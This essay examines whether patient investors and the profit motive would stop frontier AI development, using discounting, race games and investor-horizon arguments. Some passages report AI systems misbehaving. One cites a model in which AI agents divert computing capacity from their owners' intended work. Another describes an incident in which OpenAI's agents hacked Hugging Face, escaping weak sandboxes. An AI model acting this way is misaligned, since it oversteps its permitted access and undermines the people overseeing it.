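# Can the profit motive be relied on to stop AI development? Long-term investors, rivalry and power

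## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They train and run their models in data centres full of specialised chips, and someone has to pay for these long before anyone knows what the models will earn. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips) of five American technology companies will probably exceed $800 billion in 2026.

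Because AI development needs so much capital, some people who worry about it look to investors to slow it down. The Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda* describes capital as the "one powerful lever left to pull". Sovereign wealth funds, public pension systems and large endowments together manage more than $75 trillion, and they need a stable economy to earn long-term returns.

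A bolder version of the idea needs nobody to pull the lever. On this view advanced AI is simply a bad long-term investment, and the profit motive will end its development once patient investors work that out. The argument has four premises:

1. Over a decade or more, AI yields less than it costs its investors.
2. Competent long-term investors can see this.
3. Seeing it, they withhold their money.
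4. Without their money, development stops.

The claim works as a guarantee only if all four premises hold. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. If one premise fails, development might still stop for some other reason, such as a law or a technical dead end, but nobody could count on investors to stop it.

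The claim may still hold in part. If patient investors supplied half the money and then left, developers might train smaller models, or take longer over the same ones. Similarly, a contributor to *Finance and AI Timelines*, an online forum discussion, expects that companies that had to pay for data centres out of their own growth, without venture capital, might well reach the same point eventually, but much more slowly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing developers, each firm picks a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The strong claim is that investors bring the speed down to zero. Bringing it from 1 to 0.5 would double the wait for any given level of capability, which is useful if safety researchers use the time, but the firm would still reach that level.

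Evidence for one premise can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. Fortune (2026) quotes Jim Covello, a sceptic at Goldman Sachs, as saying that in many ways companies lose more money on implementing AI now than they did two years ago, even though consumers have taken it up far faster than he expected. That bears on premise 1. In the same article, George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, puts the eventual cost of AI infrastructure at $7 trillion to $8 trillion and agrees that taking over existing profits would not pay it back, yet Lee's institute is more optimistic about the long term than Covello's team. Two experienced teams at the same bank still disagree, which is a problem for premise 2 even if Covello turns out to be right.

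### What waiting costs

An investment horizon is how long an investor expects to wait before judging or needing the return. It can be very short. For example, an investor who bought Anthropic shares at the $83 offer price in November 2026 and sold them at the first day's close made 17%, based on the prices in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That investor didn't have to predict how the company would be doing in 2036.

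A discount rate is the yearly rate an investor uses to convert a future payment into its worth today, called its present value. At a rate r, a payment F due in t years has a present value of F / (1 + r)^t. At 10% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth $100 / 1.1^10, or about $38.55, today. An investor who can earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk has no reason to pay more than that, because $38.55 invested elsewhere would also grow to $100 in ten years.

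The 10% usually comes from the cost of capital, the yearly return investors require before they will fund a project of a given risk. It is a realistic figure for AI. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, pays more than 10% on some of its debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion*. Shareholders generally require a higher return than lenders because they are the first to lose money if a company fails.

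To judge a whole project, an investor adds up the present values of all that comes in and subtracts those of all that goes out. Take two invented projects that each cost $100 today. The late payer returns nothing for ten years and then $250. The early payer returns $150 after one year, but in year ten it costs the investor $100, say by damaging the rest of the portfolio. Their net present values are:

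| Discount rate | Late payer | Early payer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$53 | −$19 |
| 10% | −$4 | −$2 |
| 20% | −$60 | +$9 |

An investor who discounts at 5% funds the project with early costs and late profits and refuses the one with early profits and late costs. An investor who discounts at 20% does the reverse. If AI's costs come first and its profits late, patient investors should therefore be the most willing to fund it, contrary to the claim. The claim holds only if AI's profits come early and its costs late, and if those late costs fall on the investor. Limited liability (the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested) often prevents investors from bearing those costs.

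Another possibility is that AI might never earn back its cost, whatever the discount rate. A long horizon would then help only to the extent that it comes with better forecasting. A long horizon also doesn't guarantee a low discount rate. A pension fund that can wait forty years may still demand 10% a year from a risky project.

### Whose return

Whether AI pays depends on whose gains and losses one counts. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a new model and earns $15 billion from it, including $12 billion that customers used to pay rival developers. The developer's private return is $5 billion. If the rivals' costs stay the same, the industry as a whole is $7 billion worse off. If users also get $20 billion of extra value beyond what they pay, society is $13 billion better off, before subtracting any harm to outsiders.

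Economists call the $12 billion transfer business stealing. Stanford Economic Review (2026), following the growth theorists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, treats it as a cause of too much innovation, because each firm looks only at its own benefit. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), estimates the excess by modelling firms that compete for a few dominant positions, using figures from company accounts and disclosed deals. It puts investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if demand responds less to price. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that a few winners take most of the market. If they are even roughly right, AI could be a poor investment for someone who owns shares in every developer and a good one for someone who owns only the likely winner.

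One way to isolate the effect of rivalry is to compare what competing firms do with what a single owner of them all would do. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, make this comparison for the timing of AI deployment. They find that competition can lead firms to deploy too early when there is an advantage to being first, but that it may also delay deployment because firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

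Investors can also lose money on a technology that benefits society. The blogger abundanist, in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, expects AI to make consumers much better off without rewarding the people now putting trillions into it. Premise 1 would then be true, and stopping AI development would deprive the public of something it wanted.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that many potential AI harms fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to prevent them. Less obviously, investors can impose externalities on one another. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert some computing capacity from the work their owners intend. The more they divert across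 the economy, the more likely a loss that hits everyone. Investors allow for their own exposure to that loss, but each is too small to affect its probability, so together they can install more AI capacity than is good for them. The result depends on how the model is set up, and in one of Pinter's two-sector examples investors install too little capacity.

### Choices that depend on rivals

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do.

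In a simple model, two developers each choose to race, meaning develop AI as fast as possible, or to pace, meaning advance capability only as fast as safety. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is a dominant strategy because it gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival paces, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races). Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paced.

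If the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, because racing brings dangers that hurt the racer too, racing is no longer dominant. Both pacing and both racing are now equilibria, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes research on a partly similar situation, in which firms may prefer a slower and safer race but find it hard to slow down alone. In that research, a company that could credibly commit to caution would lead its competitors to slow down as well. Investors can face a similar problem, because refusing to fund a developer achieves little if another investor takes their place in the round.

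### Who pays, and how long they can wait

Venture funds buy stakes in young private companies. Under the definition the OECD uses, these are businesses with "perceived long-term growth potential". But a typical fund lasts about ten years and has to sell its stakes within that time, either to a buyer or through a stock market listing.

A stock market listing brings in public shareholders, who may keep their shares for decades or sell them the same day. Anthropic's November 2026 listing and private sales of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia totalled more than $107 billion, WGCU reports. A shareholder who later loses confidence in the company sells to another investor, and the company keeps the money it has already raised. The sale hurts the company only indirectly, by lowering the price at which it can issue more shares.

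Large technology companies that build with their own cash have no repayment date, so they can wait for returns as long as their older businesses keep earning and their shareholders tolerate the wait. But that cash is no longer enough. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that by June these five had already raised about $255 billion by selling shares and bonds, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

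A loan contract sets how long the lender waits to be repaid. CoreWeave must repay about $15 billion by the end of 2028 and other debts in 2030 and later, while Oracle has signed data-centre leases that run for 15 to 19 years, according to Asianet Newsable. TradingCenter.it's *Chi finanzia il boom AI?* points out that a project with good long-term prospects can still get into trouble if its income arrives after its payments fall due. But a lender needs to believe much less about AI than a shareholder does, because it only needs the borrower to stay solvent until the loan matures.

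Sovereign wealth funds and pension funds come closest to the patient investor in the claim. Universal Asset Owners describes the largest of them as having horizons "measured in decades rather than quarters". They own a share of nearly everything, so they can't escape economy-wide damage by moving their money. The Swedish pension fund AP7's *Universal Ownership* makes the same point about climate change. In principle, they have more reason than anyone to care about the industry-wide return and about externalities.

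Yet some long-term investors have already put money into AI. GIC (2026), which invests Singapore's reserves, announced in February that it had led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic alongside the investment firm Coatue. For the next round, in May, GIC (2026) listed backers including Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, as well as venture firms and asset managers. These investments don't prove that AI pays, but if premise 1 is true, the funds either failed to see it or saw it and invested anyway, perhaps expecting to sell in time. Selling may be difficult, however. At a conference reported in iAfrica's *Asian and Gulf Capital Is Funding North America's Compute Build*, Jean-Christophe Aubert of the Canadian pension manager PSP Investments wondered how the fund could "ultimately realise those assets", given how few large companies stand behind them.

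Governments can wait longest because they may not want a financial return, though elections and budgets can limit how long they wait. S&P Global (2026) calls geopolitics a key driver of where AI capital goes. The sums governments invest directly can be small. In October 2026, for example, the British Treasury announced a further £60 million for its Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in companies.

### Deterrence and care

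Investors can deter AI development, or they can make developers more careful. Deterrence reduces the amount of development, as when a developer cancels a training run for lack of money. More careful developers carry on but take more precautions. Only deterrence would support the claim that the profit motive can be relied on to stop AI development.

The same market pressure can increase both care and development. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should induce considerable safety investment for many types of accident, while the advantage of being first raises research and development spending. But it also argues that frontier developers neglect the forward-looking research that catastrophic risks call for.

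Care and deterrence can overlap in practice. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, so an investor who insisted on a year of extra tests would be imposing delay as well as care. In Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification that makes their AI agents less inclined to divert capacity. Pinter finds that more verification with capacity unchanged does not necessarily leave people better off, because when every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears. A small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification, which combines a little deterrence with care, can do better. The model economy is very simple, however, and Pinter's only estimates of magnitude come from asking AI models for plausible values.

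Evidence that investors reward caution therefore does little to support premise 3. A developer with a good safety record may even find it easier to raise money for its next model.

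## The case that patient investors would stay out

No one seems to have published the whole argument that patient investors would stop AI development. Various people have made parts of it, including some who would reject the conclusion.

The argument is strongest for investors who plan to hold a stake for twenty years. They can't count on selling it to someone more optimistic, so their return has to come from the company's profits. They might not get that return for three reasons. Competition and the cost of replacing chips could shift the gains to customers and suppliers (the commercial reason). Companies that replace workers with AI could lose the customers they depend on (the demand reason). And investors earn nothing if AI kills them or someone seizes their property (the ruin reason).

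### The commercial reason

The online essay *AGI companies won't profit from AGI* comes closest to the full argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any mental work that people can. The essay expects developers to reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. Because developers buy similar chips from the same few suppliers and train on similar data, their systems should end up with equally good software, given enough time and computing power, whatever design each company started from. Customers then have no reason to pay one developer more than another, and competition drives profit margins towards zero. Being essential wouldn't by itself make AGI profitable, just as water companies don't earn a profit merely because everyone needs water.

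On this account, the profits go to companies that sell developers something scarce, such as chips or exclusive data. Bloomberg similarly earns large margins by selling financial data to hedge funds that compete ruthlessly with one another.

Chips that age quickly would make returns even worse. Suppose a developer spends $30 billion on chips that bring in $8 billion a year after running costs. They would bring in $48 billion if they stayed useful for six years, but only $24 billion if rivals' newer chips made them worthless after three. In the second case, the developer would lose $6 billion and have to buy more chips.

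Investors who accepted all this might press developers to do less research. A contributor to *Finance and AI Timelines* thinks OpenAI's main way to improve its profits would be to slash research and development, but that its investors have little will to make it stop racing.

The essay allows for exceptions. Being the only seller of AGI for three to six months might earn a developer enough to justify the $500 billion at which investors then valued OpenAI. A developer that used a short lead to gain military and political dominance could collect monopoly profits for centuries, which the essay treats as plausible and unwelcome. The essay assumes that developers and chipmakers are separate companies, but Google designs its own AI chips, so its shareholders would still get the profit if it ended up in chips.

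A more serious problem for the claim is that investors persuaded by it could move their money from developers to chip factories and power stations, which AI development needs just as much. Some might even keep their money in developers. A commenter on the essay points out that very rich investors gain little from more money and might gladly trade it for the longer lives that AGI could bring. The essay's author largely agrees, and suspects that early backers of AI developers saw their investment as something like a donation.

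### The demand reason

Most households live mainly on wages. If AI replaced a large share of workers faster than they could find other jobs, companies would save on wages but could also sell less. Investors who own a little of every company would then lose in one part of their portfolio what they gained in another.

This reason requires much more capable AI than the commercial reason does, and it requires that nobody else spends the money workers no longer earn. In the discussion of *AGI companies won't profit from AGI*, the author accepts that automating all labour would send almost all income to the owners of capital, and expects owners of land and natural resources to become vastly richer. Whether companies then lack customers depends on how much those owners spend or invest, and on how much governments tax and redistribute.

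Even if companies as a whole would lose by replacing workers, because those workers would have less to spend, a single company may still have reason to do it. It saves the entire wage of each worker it replaces, while most of the lost spending would have gone to other companies. In a 2023 interview with The Hub, the physicist Max Tegmark said he expected companies that kept their workers to lose out to those that replaced them.

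### The ruin reason

The risk that a government will seize AI companies deters investors more than an equal risk that AI will kill everyone, because a seizure leaves their other savings intact. Suppose $100 put into AI is worth $150 today if all goes well, and $100 put into anything else is worth $100. If there is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone, whether or not this investor funds it, the AI stake is worth $75 on average and the alternative $50, because the investor might not live to use either. AI is still the better investment. If instead there is a 50% chance that a government seizes AI companies and leaves other property alone, the AI stake is still worth $75 on average but the alternative keeps its full $100, so the investor stays out.

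The danger of death should therefore deter an investor only to the extent that refusing to invest makes death less likely. This is the weak point in the argument that almost nobody would want to deploy AI that might well wipe out humanity. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) rejects that argument on the grounds that the personal cost of taking such a risk can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future. And if others would take the risk anyway, holding back prevents less. The danger of death is most convincing as a reason to stay out when an investor is so large that nobody could replace its money.

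Expropriation is the better financial argument. In *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, the blogger sergey guesses that investors have only a 20% chance of being allowed to keep enough of the gains to justify any amount of investment today. Sergey's other conditions have a combined probability of about 10%, which brings the overall chance down to 2%. These numbers are intuitions, as sergey admits. A 2% chance could still be a good bet on average if AGI would be worth many times today's world economy, but sergey doubts that people would put much of their own money on it, or stay invested when progress seemed to slow. To break even at 2%, an investor needs a payoff of 50 times the stake, or about 336 times if the payoff takes twenty years to arrive and the investor discounts at 10% a year.

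### What each reason depends on

The commercial reason depends on prices, profit margins and the working life of chips. The demand reason depends on employment and household spending. The ruin reason depends on how likely AI is to escape human control and what governments would do to the companies that own it. Evidence that developers have thin margins doesn't support the demand or ruin reasons, and it may weaken the demand reason if margins are thin because the AI isn't good enough to replace workers.

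The commercial reason for staying out can also apply to a harmless technology. If five companies sold equally good AIs that translated documents perfectly and did nothing else, all five might lose money and their investors might leave, although the product endangered nobody. A dangerous AI with only one seller could be very profitable as long as nothing went wrong. Investors who considered only profit would therefore fund the dangerous system rather than the translator.

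### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has made a more direct argument. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, he said that if AI was dangerous, people wouldn't build it. In an interview with The Hub recorded shortly before, he argued that superhuman AI won't emerge by accident, because engineers have to build it step by step, starting with weaker systems that they can switch off. He also argued that customers won't want dangerous machines, so there is "no incentive" to build them except for people with bad intentions. He said people had abandoned promising technologies before, such as nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, a plan for nuclear-powered rockets. He was confident, however, that engineers would find a way to make AI safe.

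This argument is about engineers and customers, not investors or their time horizons. Project Orion is also a poor guide to what private investors would do, because the US government was paying for it, as LeCun noted.

LeCun made the same point online that year, in an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023). He wrote that, at worst, nobody would work out how to make the systems safe and "we won't deploy them". A reader commenting below the transcript distinguishes the claim that there is no threat from the claim that people will see the threat and stop. The second claim depends on how much warning people get and how reliably a company like Meta would act on it.

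LeCun often compares AI to aircraft. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said it would be stupid to fly a thousand people across the Atlantic in an untested jet, and that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers. Airlines sold tickets while flying was still dangerous. Engineers could learn from each crash because it killed a limited number of people, but nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

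Since 2023, LeCun has put more weight on the claim that AI can be safe than on the claim that people would abandon it if it weren't. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss AI systems that do science better than people, and LeCun expects humans to remain their boss. At an event described by Brown University (2026), he warned that it might be dangerous for a system to act without being able to predict the consequences. His own company, AMI Labs, is working on systems that can predict them. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, such as the one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. If he is right, a leading developer went ahead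 without preventing a danger it could have prevented, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers have no incentive to build dangerous machines.

LeCun's view of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, is another difficulty. In 2023 he told The Hub that they were "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. Three years later, in Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he complained that much of Silicon Valley still believed in scaling them up. By October 2026 he was telling an audience in Seoul that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and arguing against a slowdown, according to Park's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). So a prominent expert judged a technology unsafe, and companies and investors carried on with it because they disagreed,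 or didn't mind. LeCun may well have been wrong in 2023, but the argument "if it's dangerous, we won't build it" works only if people agree on what is dangerous.

LeCun's own investors have not stayed out either. Observer reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, from backers including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, to pursue what LeCun hopes is a route to human-level intelligence. He has told the public not to expect it next year. These investors seem willing to wait, and they are helping to pay for advanced AI.

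### Large companies have more to lose

A related argument is that big, established companies avoid reckless bets because they have valuable businesses and reputations to protect. LeCun made a version of this argument in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a post quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative*, he wrote that established companies had "less to gain and more to lose" than start-ups from flawed public demos, and that Google and Meta could have released something similar to ChatGPT but chose not to.

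There was some truth in this. Meta had often kept AI research out of its products for fear of lawsuits and public anger. Less than two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, it released a chatbot called Galactica, then withdrew it after three days because people mocked its nonsense. But within a year of ChatGPT's release, the cautious companies were racing to bring out products, and Meta was giving away its Llama 2 model for almost anyone to use. Their caution lasted only until a smaller rival succeeded without it. Even before that, they had been cautious about releasing AI but had continued to research it in private.

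Size doesn't reliably prevent recklessness either. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues against building superintelligence, gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people. Both companies paid heavily but are still giants. These cases show that large companies with a lot to lose sometimes cut corners, though two examples chosen to make a point can't show that doing so is usually profitable.

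### The market rewards safety

The milder version of the claim is that companies have a financial reason to take precautions, because those that harm people face lawsuits, lose customers and make investors nervous. For example, Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, announced new safety features after families sued it over the deaths of teenage users.

Geoff Ralston, who runs a venture fund for AI safety companies, expects AI's growth to stall unless somebody reduces its risks. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he points out that around five billion passengers a year board aircraft because they trust them, and that cybersecurity has become a $300 billion industry that helps the internet economy grow. His fund has backed a company that develops insurance standards for AI agents and another that verifies where AI models are running.

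This encourages investors to fund AI carefully rather than stay out. Ralston wants safety to enable adoption, as it did for air travel. The companies in his fund also need customers, and a firm that sells safeguards for AI agents would have none if nobody built agents. Character.AI responded to the lawsuits by changing its product and continuing to sell it.

Externalities weaken this reward because buyers ignore them too. *Adam Smith meets AI doomers*, an online essay, gives the example of noise, where people buy the cheaper, louder product even if all of them would prefer a quieter market. A company choosing an AI supplier may also ignore the risk of a global disaster. Ralston accepts that profit alone is unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI that threatens human existence, and calls for public investment and international cooperation.

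## The case that development goes ahead regardless

Someone can accept that advanced AI is a bad long-term investment, or even that it might kill everyone, and still expect companies to build it. Some blame decision-makers who look only at the short term. Others think that a company that stopped would achieve nothing because a rival would carry on, that the people in charge want power more than profit, or that a few optimists are enough to pay for everything. More patient decision-makers would solve the first problem but might do little about rivalry, ambition or optimism.

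### Pay for short-term results

In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2025), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says that short-term profits drive the research for the companies' owners. He adds that researchers follow their curiosity about the next problem, such as how to make a computer generate convincing videos, rather than starting by asking what will become of humanity.

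If Hinton is right about the owners, AI resembles a project that makes money early and does harm later, after the people who decide have been paid. Longer horizons would then help, and a company could create them by, for example, paying its executives in shares that they can't sell for ten years. That would do less to change what researchers do, because their curiosity doesn't depend on when they get paid.

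Short-term profits don't explain the investment in AI very well. Krueger (2026), a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies can pay such high salaries because investors believe the companies will build AGI. Krueger doubted that current profits are driving the investment and said that Amazon went about ten years without making any (transcript on openparliament.ca).

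Hinton's argument works better for share prices than for profits. If investors come to believe that a company will earn a fortune in 2040, its shares rise now, and an executive can sell some long before anyone finds out whether the belief was right. But short-sighted executives can't raise the money by themselves. They need buyers who believe in the distant profits, or who hope to sell to such people later.

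### Someone else will build it

Katja Grace's analysis for AI Impacts gives the example of someone who sees the danger and goes ahead anyway. This person has to decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet or try to call off the project. They believe that models threaten humanity's existence once they reach some unknown size, and they think there is a 1% chance that this model has reached it. Calling off the project would badly damage their career. They care a lot about humanity's future, but value it at less than ten times their career.

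Calling off the project makes sense for them only if

p × F > C

where p is the amount by which stopping lowers the chance of disaster, F is what humanity's future is worth to this person, and C is what they lose by stopping. If stopping costs them their whole career, C is one career, while p × F is less than 1% of ten careers, or a tenth of a career. So they deploy the model. Nearly all of the risk falls on other people. If a million of those people each valued humanity's future at just one career, a 1% risk would cost them 10,000 careers between them, all to save one.

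Someone who cared more about the future might decide differently, but how much more they would need to care depends on what rivals do:

| Chance that a rival deploys an equally dangerous model anyway | Reduction in the chance of disaster | Careers that humanity's future must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 percentage point | More than 100 |
| 90% | 0.1 points | More than 1,000 |
| 99% | 0.01 points | More than 10,000 |
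| 100% | None | No value is high enough |

A longer horizon raises F, because a patient person gives more weight to the future. A higher F can change the decision if rivals might hold back, but not if they are certain to carry on. Rivals are close to certain to carry on when a pension fund turns down a place in an oversubscribed funding round, since another investor will take the place.

Customers can reason in the same way. In another of Grace's examples, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that AI systems like this are gradually taking power away from humanity, but hiring one adds too little to the problem to justify paying $9,900 more for a human. The client therefore hires the AI, whereas LeCun expected customers to refuse dangerous machines.

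Some leaders of AI companies seem to think along these lines. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, believes that the heads of the main companies all want to "disarm". Russell told reporters that they can't do so alone because competitors would overtake them and investors would throw them out (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Some of them had told him this privately, according to Courthouse News. If so, investors currently punish companies that stop, which is the opposite of what the claim requires.

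In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training a model if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because of competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. Anthropic warns in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". In that case stopping would make disaster more likely, and even someone who cared only about humanity's future should carry on. Anthropic has a financial interest in believing this, because it makes its money by continuing development, and it acknowledges in the policy that the situation has not yet arisen.

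The argument depends on rivals being able to continue. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that authoritarian countries would keep going even if all the democratic ones stopped. Yet Amodei also wants to deny those countries chips for a few years, to give democracies time to be more careful. That plan can work only if a rival without chips falls behind.

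The pseudonymous A. Nobody takes the most absolute position in *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, arguing that even if a few very rich and powerful people saw the danger, someone else would push on, because AI can be developed in a basement with enough computing power. But in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Krueger tells the committee that the most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and need very specialised chips, without which the race couldn't continue at anything like its current pace. The amounts companies are spending suggest that Krueger is right, at least about frontier models.

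Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the same hearing that companies can't end the race by themselves even if they want to, but that governments can. So Krueger and Aguirre expect development to go ahead unless somebody outside the industry stops it, which they think is possible.

Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, also questions whether racing makes sense for the racers. One side can win a normal arms race, but Grace points out that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. A company that expected to lose control of its own system would gain little by finishing first.

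Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think people make too much of the idea that developers build AI because it will be built anyway. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine an OpenAI researcher who expects disaster whether or not they work there, and so thinks they might as well take the six- or seven-figure salary. They accept that some people think like this. Elon Musk said in 2025 that AI was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. But they doubt that this is the main motive at most companies. They also note that researchers who now say China would otherwise get there first weren't saying so when OpenAI began.

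### Motives other than money

Krueger told the committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution. The idea played a part in OpenAI's history. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against the company, Musk traced OpenAI's origins to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Fortune, 2026). Musk and Sam Altman set up OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 because they feared that companies such as Google would control AI.

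The founders soon began to worry about one another. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned in internal emails that a proposed structure would give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", TechSpot reports. At the trial, each side accused the other of having wanted control, according to ABC News. Accusations in a lawsuit are poor evidence of motives, but Brockman and Sutskever wrote their emails years before the trial, about a technology that did not yet exist. Governments can have similar ambitions. Bove quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

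Patience doesn't restrain people with these motives, and it may encourage them. Someone who hopes to control the world's most powerful technology for decades already thinks long-term. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the blogger Noah Smith (2026) describes another such motive. A person who expects to die within a few decades might accept a 25% chance that AI kills them in ten years in exchange for a 25% chance that it lets them live for ever.

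Suppose this person would otherwise live another 40 years, that AI makes no difference to their lifespan in the remaining 50% of cases, and that "for ever" means 1,000 years. The gamble then gives them 272.5 years on average instead of 40. But if they discount future years of life by 5% a year, as investors discount future money, the gamble is worth only 15.5 years today, compared with 17.2 for an ordinary life. A patient person would therefore accept the gamble and an impatient one would refuse it, provided that neither cares much about anyone else. Smith doubts that immortality is the companies' main motive, and gives more weight to their fear that someone worse will build AI first.

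People who don't care about profit may still need investors who do. By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised that advanced AI would cost more than a non-profit could raise, Fortune reports, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. If investors refuse, ambitious developers can continue only if someone else pays, such as a very rich founder or a government.

### A few optimists are enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates the action's value to the common good and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error.

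Suppose the true value is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of overestimating the value enough to act. With N people, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. The action goes ahead even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because one person is enough to take it and the highest of several estimates is usually too high.

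Similarly, a pessimistic investor can refuse to fund a company but can't stop an optimist from funding it. *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (2009) explains the economist Edward Miller's argument that a share's price reflects the expectations of only the most optimistic minority of potential investors. On this argument, the most optimistic investor sets the pace of AI development, however many cautious ones stay away.

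Miller's argument requires the optimists to be rich enough to buy all the shares, which is a hard condition to meet for AI. Suppose 100 investors have $10 billion each, and AI is as bad an investment as the action in the model. About 16 of them will overestimate it enough to invest, which raises $160 billion. That is enough for a developer that needs $50 billion, but not for one that needs $500 billion. As AI gets more expensive, developers have to persuade investors who are less and less optimistic, so a patient majority that stayed out could eventually slow them down. The calculation also assumes that investors make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same forecasts, they may all be too optimistic or too pessimistic at once.

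Investors who know about this problem can correct for it. Armstrong (2016) notes that the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the most, and that bidders can protect themselves by bidding less. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in one version of their model, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value of acting at above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at above 1. Investors have a particular reason to be careful because they lose money if they overpay, unless they can sell to someone else in time.

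Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, show that the chance to sell can push a share's price above what any investor thinks it is worth. In their example, a share pays either $1 or nothing in each period, and two groups of investors disagree about how likely the next payment is. After a period without a payment, the first group would pay $1.33 for the share if they had to keep it forever, and the second would pay $1.45. Yet the price is about $1.85, because the first group buys the share planning to sell it to the second for about $2.08 after a payment makes the second group more optimistic.

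If everyone had to keep the share forever, its price would fall from $1.85 to $1.45. Longer horizons therefore help, but they remove only the part of the price that comes from resale, and the more optimistic group would still buy the share. The example also excludes short selling, in which pessimists borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Short sellers can bring down an inflated price, although private companies are hard to short. Harrison and Kreps expected some speculation to survive even with short selling.

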